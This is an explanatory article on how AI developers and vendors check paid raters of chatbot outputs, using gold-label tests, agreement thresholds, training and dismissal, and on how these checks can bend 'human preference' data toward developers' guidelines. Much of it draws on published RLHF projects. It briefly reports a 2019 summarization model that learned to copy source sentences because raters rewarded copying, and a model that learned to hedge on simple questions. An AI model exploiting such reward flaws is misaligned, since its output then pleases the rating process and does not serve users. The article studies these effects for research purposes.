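# Rater quality control and conformity to guidelines in human feedback data

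## What do paid raters do for an AI developer, and what does quality control check?

AI developers, the organisations that train chatbots, pay people to judge what their models write. These raters compare two responses and pick the better one, score a response against a list of criteria, or rewrite a response that falls short. Their judgments make up human feedback data, which the developer uses to train or evaluate the model. Developers often leave the hiring to a vendor, a company that recruits, manages and pays raters. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper report on thousands of such raters, who correct chatbots in fields including medicine and astrophysics and earn more than data annotators in Nairobi or Bogotá.

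Vendors and developers check raters' work because careless or dishonest ratings would otherwise affect the model. They plant questions with known answers, measure how often raters agree, hold training sessions, and drop raters who score badly. These checks keep out bad data, but they may also push raters toward the answers the developer would have given. If so, data presented as human preferences reflect the developer's norms.

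### One comparison from start to finish

Raters start from guidelines, which are written instructions on how to judge outputs. Developers and vendors rarely publish them, but one set became public by accident in July 2025. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page "Updated Safety Guidance" that Surge AI, a vendor whose clients include Google and OpenAI, had left open on Google Docs. Much of it consists of paired cases. Under the guidance, a chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may answer "how do people break into office buildings?" by describing unsecured entrances in general terms. It should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda but may tell an inoffensive joke about gay people. It should never give medical advice and should refer the user to a professional. Raters should mark claims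 that AI will take over the world as "Unrelated to Safety".

According to the guidance, raters who mark as unsafe something they would personally allow "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". The rater's own view is therefore useful here, but only as a hint that she has read a rule too strictly. Inc. quotes no matching advice for a rater who would personally forbid what the rules permit. Surge told the magazine that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, although Inc. gives July 2024 as the date of the last update. Inc. did not tie the rules to any particular chatbot, so they are better evidence of what guidelines look like than of how any one model came to behave.

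Suppose a user asks how people break into office buildings and the model produces two responses. Response A is a polite refusal, and response B is a short, general paragraph about doors that staff leave unlocked. The vendor's platform sends the pair to a rater who thinks A is the wiser reply but picks B because the guidelines favour it. A reviewer, perhaps a more experienced rater, compares her choice with the guidelines and approves it. If she had picked A, the reviewer might have sent the task back with a comment. The developer receives the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but no record that the rater preferred A.

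The details vary by project. For *Llama 2* (2023), a chat model from Meta, raters wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses using Meta's criteria, with separate guidelines for safety. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that the developer and the commercial vendor settle a contract, agree on detailed instructions covering corner cases and priorities, and then exchange data in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and teams expect to discard a larger share of the early batches.

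The developer next uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, gives the arithmetic in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For each pair, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the response the rater chose, y_l the one she rejected, r the reward model's score, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, σ gives 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores toward the rater's choice. The formula has no term for why she chose it. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and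 nine responses at a time, and the team split each ranking into all its pairs, so a single ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. One person's misreading of a rule can enter the training data 36 times for one prompt.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to train the chatbot. The developer has the chatbot answer many prompts, scores each answer with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF by contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning, where an engineer writes the reward by hand. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but they depend just as much on the raters' labels.

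### Four controls and the faults they look for

A gold-label check is a test item with an answer fixed in advance. The vendor may give it openly in an entrance test or hide it among ordinary tasks, and scores raters by how often they give the fixed answer. An agreement threshold is how much raters must agree on an item's label before the developer trusts the label or the raters. In a calibration session, raters compare their ratings with a reference or with one another's and adjust. Pay and removal rules make a rater's pay or continued access to work depend on the results, for instance through a bonus for accuracy or dismissal after repeated failures.

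Quality control targets raters who click through without reading, who read carefully but misunderstand the instructions, or who commit fraud, for example by letting someone else use their account. It also targets raters who lack the knowledge the task demands. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding that people favour assertive responses over factual ones, since facts are hard to judge without outside help. Even good raters' labels can drift over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this drift among the common sources of error in preference data and gives calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedy.

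A failed check does not show why the rater failed it. If a rater chooses the refusal in the break-in case when the gold label is B, she may have clicked at random, missed the difference between "how do I" and "how do people", or fully understood the rule and thought it irresponsible. A warning suits random clicking, and retraining suits a misreading. If she disagrees with the rule, there is nothing to correct unless her job is to apply it regardless of her opinion.

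The Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* advise developers to run a small pilot first, with people like the eventual raters, to find out whether the instructions are clear. Without a pilot, raters may be penalised for errors caused by unclear instructions. The guidelines also advise paying for all completed work except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud. This is sensible, but a low score on gold labels does not by itself prove fraud.

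### Agreement can be wrong

Most of these controls measure reliability, the consistency of a measurement. Developers also need validity, which means measuring what they intended to measure, and even perfectly consistent ratings can lack it.

Guidelines might include a flat rule that the better response is always the one that gives no medical advice. A user writes that his father has collapsed and is not breathing. One response tells him to call an ambulance and start chest compressions. The other apologises and recommends seeing a healthcare professional. Five raters apply the rule and all choose the apology, and if the vendor shows them the same pair a month later, they will presumably choose it again. But the developer wanted to know which response was safer for the user, and on that question all five labels are wrong, because whoever wrote the rule forgot emergencies. A check against a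 gold label written from the same rule would pass these five raters and fail a sixth who noticed the problem and chose the other response.

An ambiguous word can cause the same problem even without a bad rule. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will look highly consistent on repeated items while rating something the developer did not ask about. Repeating items won't reveal this, so someone has to study how raters interpret the criterion, by interviewing them or comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

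Reliability still matters, because random answers give the developer no information, and care over validity cannot fix that. But a rise in agreement does not prove that the labels have become more accurate, since raters may only have become better at following the same guidelines.

### How a check can move data toward a standard

Guideline conformity means giving the answer that follows from the guidelines or that their authors would give, regardless of the rater's own opinion. A quality control check can increase conformity in the data by selecting which raters stay, changing the answers they give, or dropping labels after collection.

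In a hypothetical example, 100 raters independently judge the earlier break-in pair. Seventy choose B, the general answer, and 30 choose A, the refusal. The gold label is B. If the vendor removes 22 of the 30 dissenters, 70 of the remaining 78 raters, or about 90%, favor B, though nobody has changed their mind. If the vendor instead keeps everyone and a training session leads 20 dissenters to switch, 90 of 100 choose B. If the developer keeps every rater, trains nobody and deletes 22 of the labels for A as errors, 70 of the remaining 78 labels are for B.

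All three datasets affect the reward model in much the same way. Under the loss given above, the best-fitting difference in score between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If B is preferred 70% of the time, the difference is 0.85, and at 90% it is 2.2. At 90%, the reward model's scores represent a contested judgment as a fairly clear one, and training pushes the chatbot more strongly toward B.

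There is some evidence that each route operates, though little of it isolates conformity. On selection, Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two human feedback datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. When they filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This suggests that the choice of which raters to keep can change the results substantially. But because the filter targeted inconsistency rather than disagreement with an official answer, we can't tell from this result whether selection favours a developer's view.

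Kaufmann and colleagues describe two early projects on training language models from feedback that bear on whether quality control changes raters' answers. In the first, by Ziegler and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with their paid raters only 38% or 46%, depending on the task. In the second, Stiennon and colleagues gave raters detailed instructions, a direct way to contact the researchers and feedback on their work. They reported 77% agreement between raters and researchers, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The feedback may not account for the whole rise, because raters chose among four responses in the first project and between two in the second, which made chance agreement much more likely in the second.

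Dropped labels are the easiest to document because dataset developers often report what they discarded. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, removed 15% of its samples because raters could not agree on the preferred output. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when chatbots should apply a user's stored preferences, had three people label each item and kept only the unanimous cases. Both are evaluation sets, where a clear answer key is useful. Applying the same rule to training data would leave the reward model without examples of questions on which people disagree.

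An outsider who sees only the finished labels cannot tell the routes apart. They would also need the answers of the raters who were let go, the answers from before and after training, and the unfiltered labels. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Whose standard, and is conformity a fault?

Quality checks move data toward the answers that whoever wrote the standard counts as right. Sometimes the developer wrote it. Willison (2025) quotes a Reuters report on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, which defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the company's staff and contractors. Sometimes the developer disclaims the standard. *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) relays a Business Insider report on a spreadsheet that told Surge's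 raters which websites to use and which to avoid while they worked on Anthropic's model. Anthropic said that it had not known about the spreadsheet and that the vendor had made it. If so, raters who followed the list were conforming to a standard the developer had never seen. Public bodies can also influence the standard. A Chinese draft, CNCERT/CC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, sets requirements for annotation rules, annotators and the verification of their work.

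A developer may be paying raters to conform to its guidelines. A company that has decided how its chatbot should handle questions about burglary needs people to apply that decision to thousands of cases, and a rater who substitutes her own view has done the job badly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes such raters as extending the designers' judgment, and contrasts them with raters whose judgments should count as evidence or carry authority of their own. Conformity becomes a problem when a developer asks people what they prefer, removes or retrains those who answer unexpectedly, and then presents the result as human preference.

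The InstructGPT team wrote that the model followed the preferences of its raters, who were influenced by their instructions, by who gave them, and by being paid. The team wrote that the model also followed "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the guidelines and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, but they did not measure how much the labels reflected each group's preferences. A year later, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) still listed as an open question whether professional crowdworkers who are told to follow a set of preferences follow the instructions or their own values. The answer probably differs from item to item within a single shift, since even 83 pages of rules leave many cases to the rater.

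## What quality control have AI developers reported using?

Six papers from 2019 to 2023 describe how developers chose, trained, checked and dropped their raters. The models they cover are no longer current, but later reports give less detail. Three of the six papers come from OpenAI, where researchers began to supervise raters closely after an early project went wrong.

### A vendor's checks miss a problem (2019)

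Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 language model on human choices in four tasks. Two tasks involved continuing a story, either cheerfully or with vivid description, and two involved summarizing either news articles or Reddit posts. Raters picked the best of four candidate texts. They received a few lines of instructions per task, which the researchers supplemented with about 100 example comparisons of their own (about 50 for the story tasks).

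Scale AI, the vendor, handled most of the quality control. It taught the task to a small group of trusted raters and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into its freelancers' ordinary work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Sometimes Scale also compared the work with a few labels from the researchers. The checks therefore mostly measured whether freelancers agreed with other raters, and only indirectly whether they agreed with the researchers.

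Afterwards two researchers labelled a sample of 100 items that five raters had each answered. Each item had four options, so random clicking would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time on cheerful continuations and 61% on Reddit summaries. The paper's main text gives the agreement between researchers and raters as 38% on continuations and 46% on summaries, but an appendix table lists those figures as agreement between one rater and another. The table's figures for researchers and raters are 44% and 38%, so the main text may have quoted the wrong row. In either case, the researchers agreed with raters much less often than with each other.

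In the appendix figures for summaries, raters agreed with one another more often (46%, ±2 points) than with the researchers (38%, ±5 points). The raters may therefore have shared a standard of their own, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

The mismatch showed in the trained model's summaries, which copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Raters chose the model's summary over the human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers had wanted something better than copying, and suspected that raters looked for copied text because it let them quickly confirm that a summary was accurate.

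The raters' preference for copying was defensible under their instructions, though. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had said nothing against copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate in 26 and 29 of them, against 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. A rater could apply the written rules strictly and still reward copying, which the researchers did not want. Hidden test items would not necessarily reveal the problem, because other raters had labelled them from the same rules.

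OpenAI collected labels while the model was training, which made quality control harder. By the time Scale identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that rater's answers. The test items also came from the untrained model, so as training changed the model's writing, raters could in principle tell them from real work. The team concluded that it should collect labels in batches. It also recommended less ambiguous tasks, such as asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary.

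### Researchers supervise the raters themselves (2020)

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) aimed for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired raters because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. Many of them had worked on an earlier project the year before. In their view, it had produced summaries that raters thought good and researchers thought fairly poor. Even careful raters could have been answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind, so catching more careless freelancers would not have closed that gap. The team therefore moved to large batches, which left time for checks, and dealt with raters directly.

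The researchers first did many comparisons themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, discussed their disagreements and then drafted instructions for a larger group. They recruited new raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge. These raters received paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The written instructions listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance but gave no firm rules for weighing them against each other. According to the instructions, raters would learn this "through practice and feedback on our website".

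During the main work, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement and show raters where they had differed. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and occasionally discuss disagreements with a researcher by video. The team paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison, and fired the lowest performers. Another step, which had more to do with validity than agreement, was to have raters write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it.

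Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), but these figures come only from comparisons between summaries by a single early model, which the researchers had labelled most heavily. Across all the data used to train the reward model, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time (±3 points). Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

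With two options instead of four, random clicking gives 50%. To compare the two projects, one can work out how far agreement had moved from chance toward perfection:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On Reddit summaries, agreement among researchers barely changes on this scale, from 0.48 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020. Agreement between researchers and raters rises from 0.17 to 0.46, or from 0.28 if the 2019 paper's main text is right, so offering fewer options doesn't fully explain the improvement. Some of it may come from the 2020 team leaving out comparisons on which either side was indifferent. The team also changed rater selection, training, feedback and removal together, so the effect of each change can't be separated using these figures.

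Removing data after collection seems to have helped little. When Stiennon and colleagues excluded raters with poorer agreement, the reward model did not improve, and excluding low-confidence labels made it worse. Raters who failed the training had already left the pool, so this does not show that entrance tests are useless. Taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

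Discussion may have mattered more. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The discussed comparisons may have differed in other ways. Still, the researchers apparently worked out their standard partly by talking, and they then trained raters to match it.

### Choosing raters by agreement or by conversation (2022)

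For InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the same approach to a much wider range of prompts, some of them on sensitive subjects. It hired about 40 raters through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening process described in an appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Candidates flagged text likely to provoke strong negative feelings and ranked model responses by overall quality, and the researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. The researchers also scored candidates' written answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7. Because the team could not legally hire by demographic group, it asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flags, 75% agreement on rankings and 6 out of 7 for writing, and made the final selection subjectively.

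Raters who passed the screening test went through onboarding and received detailed instructions for each task. They agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test, to see whether its results held for people who had produced none of the training data. Members of this group agreed with each other 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time. The comparison is not a proper test of whether screening makes raters more uniform, because the two groups may have judged different material. Neither figure measures agreement with the researchers, which the screening selected for.

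The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened raters did. The team also divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Both results suggest that InstructGPT had not merely learned the quirks of a few people. They are weaker evidence about contested cases, because only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model had sensitive content, and a difference confined to those prompts would barely change an overall rate.

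While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. The correct choice between the same two responses could therefore change. If one response gave a user the risky advice he asked for and another withheld it, a rater could correctly choose the first when labeling training data and the second during evaluation, without changing her mind. For borderline cases in the evaluations, OpenAI asked raters which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so their own preferences could still affect the ratings.

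The team also suspected that its instructions had contributed to InstructGPT's occasional hedging on simple questions. It had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, so they may have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model may have learned this preference. The team called for more study of how different instructions change raters' labels. If the team's suspicion is right, the instructions are one way the model came to follow the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'.

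*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic judged crowdworkers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and did not filter them by agreement. Anthropic supposed that people who wrote well and kept a discussion interesting would also be better judges of which responses were helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful and honest of two responses or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Anthropic expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, which is a reason to leave raters some discretion. It still gave them the rule that lying isn't helpful.

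When Anthropic later compared its researchers' choices with the crowdworkers', it found average agreement of about 63%, which it called poor. That is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with nearly half for OpenAI's summary raters in 2020. Such a gap would be expected if selecting and training raters for agreement pulls their answers toward the researchers'. But open-ended conversations may also be harder to judge than summaries, and an unfiltered pool may contain more careless people. Anthropic's criterion is not neutral either, even though it doesn't measure agreement. People who write sophisticated dialogues may share an education or an outlook, which could affect the data.

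### Longer tests and narrower questions (2023)

Meta published the most elaborate entrance tests of the six projects. The appendix to *Llama 2* describes four of them:

- The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the opening part to continue and an average score of 4 on the rest.
- The second had 42 questions, covering sensitive topics, the ranking of answers and some writing. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing.
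- For the third, Meta first collected answers from its own team. Candidates passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26 questions.
- In the last, candidates wrote responses to prompts, and Meta assessed each response by hand.

These tests measure both skills the job requires, such as grammar, and agreement with the team's preferences. A candidate may fail to match those preferences just because they want something different from a chatbot. Coyne treats testing raters against the designers' own labels as a clear sign that the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgment.

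Choosing raters more strictly does not help much if the question they are asked is unclear. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and *Llama 2* gives examples on which they disagree. A response explaining how organisers set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell customers cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. A rater who must pick one overall winner in such cases has to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness, or guess how the developer would.

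Raters for *Safe RLHF* (2023) normally judged helpfulness and safety separately. To measure how this affected agreement, the team also asked raters for a single overall preference, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Raters agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall preference. Agreement between raters and researchers, which the team called the approval rate, was also higher with separate questions. This comparison is the closest to a controlled experiment in these six papers. The gain came from a clearer task, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended four years earlier, and did not depend on removing any raters.

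Labeling helpfulness and harmlessness separately also lets the developer, rather than the raters, decide how to balance them during training. Raters probably agreed more in part because they no longer had to weigh one against the other, which was the most contestable part of the judgment. A developer can therefore raise agreement and gain control over the result without asking any rater to give up her view of what is helpful or safe.

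### The six projects side by side

The agreement figures below are raw, with no correction for chance.

| Project | What the developer or vendor checked | Training and contact | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Match with trusted raters on hidden items | Short instructions and 50–100 examples from researchers; vendor ran the work | Researchers and raters: 44% and 38% (appendix figures, four options) |
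| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Speed and match with researchers | Paid training with explained answers, chat room, video calls | Researchers and raters: 73% overall, 77% on a subset |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Match with researchers on flags and rankings; quality of writing; self-reported knowledge of sensitive speech | Onboarding, detailed instructions, chat room | Among raters: 72.6% screened, 77.3% unscreened |
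| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Sophistication and variety of conversations | Told to reward helpful and honest responses | Researchers and raters: about 63% |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Language skills; match with Meta's criteria and preferences; quality of writing | Separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety | Pass mark of 80% on one test |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Match with researchers | Separate questions on helpfulness and safety | Among raters: 69.00% and 66.53%, against 61.65% for one overall preference |

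The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to rank, because some measure raters' agreement with researchers, others measure agreement among raters, and the material ranged from Reddit posts to open conversation. A pass mark is an entry requirement and does not measure how often raters agreed once they started work.

OpenAI (from 2020) and Meta both report selecting raters partly for agreement with their own staff. How much this changed the labels can only be inferred.

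### What developers and researchers disclose now

Later documents contain much less information to compare. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) audits the published documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The audit covers documentation up to August 2025, including that for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Llama 4. Its ten questions about each family include how the developer hired, selected and prepared raters and whether it filtered their data.

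Developers mostly explain what form the feedback took, such as a choice between two responses. They give little detail on how they selected and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data, and they document filtering poorly. They also rarely specify how to handle conflicts between helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, although in InstructGPT's case that instruction could decide which response was right. Chalkidis criticises recent work in particular for not disclosing how human feedback was collected. The audit leaves out the French developer Mistral AI because its documents do not meaningfully discuss the subject. For one model, Mistral mentioned only "a paired feedback dataset".

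Commercial secrecy is one likely reason developers don't describe their quality control. Another is that they increasingly train on data generated by models, so some steps may involve fewer raters than before. A missing description therefore doesn't show that a developer has stopped checking its raters or relaxed its standards. But outsiders have to rely on descriptions of pipelines from 2023 or earlier, which may not reflect current practice.

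Academic papers also have gaps in their reporting. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They searched the field's leading publications from 2018 to 2025 for terms such as "human evaluation" and extracted 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers. The tasks cover many kinds of labelling, so the survey is evidence about the field's reporting habits and only indirect evidence about chatbot developers.

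Gemini-3.1-Pro, a language model, extracted up to 26 kinds of detail for each task. The researchers checked its output against 72 tasks that people had coded by hand and then discussed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.606 between the model and the final human coding, and 0.585 between people coding separately. Because even academics reading the same paper often disagreed about what it reported, the survey is more reliable on broad patterns than on any single paper.

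For each task, Kunilovskaya and colleagues also calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported, so reporting 6 of 15 gives a score of 0.4. They did not penalize tasks with only one annotator for omitting agreement between annotators, and they expected five extra details about annotators' backgrounds when a task was subjective. The score measures only disclosure, so a paper gets the same credit for fully describing a bad training session as a good one.

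Reporting improved over the period but stayed uneven. Papers frequently described how annotators were recruited, what expertise they had and how much they labelled. They often omitted training, pay, the method of settling disagreements and the agreement values, especially for human evaluations of models. Readers may therefore be unable to tell whether the people who judged a model's answers had been trained toward a particular answer.

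## How do gold-label checks work, and whose answers count as gold?

Developers now disclose little about how they check raters, but vendors publish manuals for their checking tools, and researchers have tested similar tools in experiments. These sources describe gold-label checks in enough detail to calculate how a check affects a pool of raters.

### From choosing items to removing raters

A gold-label check requires someone to choose the gold items and set their answers first. Appen, a vendor whose platform companies use to label data, calls these items "test questions". According to *Quality Management*, an Appen lesson for customers, the owner of a job writes its test questions, and the platform compares each rater's answer with the owner's. The owner's answers therefore count as gold in this system. For chatbot ratings, the owner would be the developer or a vendor acting for it.

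The owner can take gold items from finished work or write them to catch a particular mistake. If raters often miss the difference between "how do I break in" and "how do people break in", she might write ten items that depend on that wording. These will reveal the mistake sooner than random items, but they will also catch raters who disagree with the rule, so she should ask some raters for their reasons before she finalizes the gold answers.

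The vendor then mixes the gold items into ordinary work. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010), workers judged product search results for an online retailer. Each worker first had to judge 20 results with known answers, and after that about five in every 25 had known answers. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a smaller system at the health-AI company Qure.ai, where three paid annotators transcribe and translate calls to a hotline in Mozambique. Each batch of 30 recordings contains three that trusted colleagues have already annotated, and the annotators don't know which three.

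The vendor scores each rater over a window of gold items. A longer window is fairer because luck affects the score less, but it is slower. At three gold items per batch, a score based on 20 items takes seven batches, or 210 recordings. Under the rules in Appen's *Guide To Test Question Settings*, a rater has to stay above a minimum accuracy at all times. Suppose the minimum is 80% and a rater normally matches the gold answer 95% of the time. She has about a 2% chance of missing two or more of her first five items, which would put her at 60% or lower, but only about a 0.3% chance of scoring below 80% over 20 items.

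Finally, the vendor acts on the score. Le and colleagues warned workers whose accuracy was too low, told them to reread the instructions, and blocked them if they did not improve. Appen removes a rater who falls below the minimum and disregards all of her answers on the job, including correct ones and any careful judgments she made on ordinary items before she failed.

Raters can object to a gold item. If too many of them miss and contest an owner's test questions, Appen pauses the job and emails the owner, who can then edit the questions. This helps catch typing errors and badly worded questions, but the owner decides whether to accept the objections. If the owner still believes the answer is correct, Appen advises clarifying the instructions, rephrasing the question or giving better examples. These changes help raters who misunderstood the owner, but those who understood and disagreed only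 learn more exactly what the owner wants.

### Silent checks select, visible checks also teach

A gold-label check can be silent or visible. With Appen's "Hide Answer" setting, raters don't see the correct answer or know that they have been tested. Appen recommends this setting to owners who worry that raters are sharing answers, but warns that raters won't learn from the questions. A silent check affects the data mainly by determining which raters stay. A rater who receives a warning may try to guess what she did wrong, but the check doesn't show her the correct answer.

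With a visible check, the rater learns what she should have chosen and often why. Le and colleagues gave workers instant feedback with an explanation. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* tells owners to explain their answers very clearly, because test questions train raters as well as test them. Appen's *ADAP Quality Flow Test Questions*, which promotes a newer version of the tool for both objective and subjective tasks, promises feedback that "helps contributors align with the guidelines".

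Visible gold can make work more accurate. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports that, after refinements to the method, workers drew boxes around objects in images 7% more accurately than the baseline. Anyone can see whether a box fits an object, so a worker whose boxes move closer to the gold has almost certainly improved. But if the feedback is that a refusal was too cautious, she learns what the person who wrote the gold label considers too cautious. Nobody can tell from her later labels whether she has also come to agree.

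### What selection does to a pool of raters

Selection alone can change a pool a good deal, even with a silent check. Take a test of 20 gold items with a pass mark of 16, and let p be the probability that a rater matches the gold on any one item. Her probability of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 16 to 20

where k is the number of items she matches and C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick which ones. A rater who matches the gold 95% of the time passes with probability 0.997. One who matches it 75% of the time passes with probability 0.41. Someone who clicks at random between two responses has p = 0.5 and passes about 0.6% of the time, so the test is very good at finding her.

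If a pool of 100 raters starts as half 95% raters and half 75% raters, and those who fail are not replaced, about 50 of the 95% raters and 21 of the 75% raters remain after one round. The 75% raters' share of the pool falls from half to 29% after that round, 15% after a second, and 7% after a third.

The raters who get 75% of items right may be careless and miss a quarter of the items more or less at random. Or they may read every item closely but reject one rule in the guidelines that decides a quarter of all items. If the vendor draws the gold items at random from all the work, a rater of either kind passes with probability 0.41, and three rounds reduce either kind to 7% of the pool.

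A fixed test can fail raters who disagree with a rule on principle more often than careless raters. Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20 gold items, and exactly five items depend on a rule that a careful rater rejects. If she matches the gold label on every other item, she scores 15 each time and always fails. A careless rater who averages 15 still passes 41% of the time because her score varies.

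The effect on the finished labels also depends on the cause. This example assumes that the 95% raters' few misses fall evenly across all items. If the 75% raters are careless, the share of labels on a typical item that differ from the gold falls from about 15% at the start to about 6% after three rounds, and the developer has removed mostly noise. If the 75% raters are dissenters, the share on the contested items falls from about 53% to 33% after one round and 11% after three, which changes the majority answer on a quarter of the work.

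A vendor could often tell careless raters from those who disagree with a rule by checking which gold items they missed, not just their total scores. Careless errors are scattered across subjects and may change when an item is repeated, whereas errors from disagreement recur and cluster around one rule. Someone who has misread the rule produces the same pattern, so the vendor would have to ask raters why they chose their answers to tell misreading from disagreement.

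### The mix of gold answers shifts other answers

How often each answer appears in a visible check can also influence raters, even when every answer is correct. Le and colleagues noticed that workers learned which answer was usually right in the training questions, and designed an experiment to measure the effect.

Workers sorted search results into four categories: "Matching", "Not Matching", "Spam" and "Off Topic". For someone searching for an iPhone, an iPhone case is relevant but does not match. Experts from the retailer had already judged the results, and their judgments served as gold. The researchers randomly assigned workers to five simultaneous versions of the task, with the same instructions and pay. Only the mix of answers in the training questions differed, with "Not Matching" making up between 8% and 84% of them. In every version, the experts had labeled about 83% of the test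 results "Not Matching".

The middle column below gives the share of truly non-matching results that the average worker recognised. The right-hand column is approximate because it is calculated from the published averages.

| "Not Matching" among training questions | Non-matching results labelled correctly | All test results labelled "Not Matching" |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 70% | about 64% |
| 23% | 71% | about 66% |
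| 47% | 77% | about 69% |
| 56% | 80% | about 72% |
| 84% | 83% | about 75% |

The more often "Not Matching" was the right answer in training, the more often workers chose it later, with a difference of about 11 points between the two extremes. Because most test results were non-matching, this raised individual workers' average accuracy from 69% to 79%. Majority-vote accuracy, however, was highest, at 87.7%, with the most even mix of training answers. With the mix closest to the test results, it was 85%, only slightly above the 82.7% from answering "Not Matching" every time. Le and colleagues concluded that workers who expect one answer tend to miss the exceptions, and they recommended a balanced training set.

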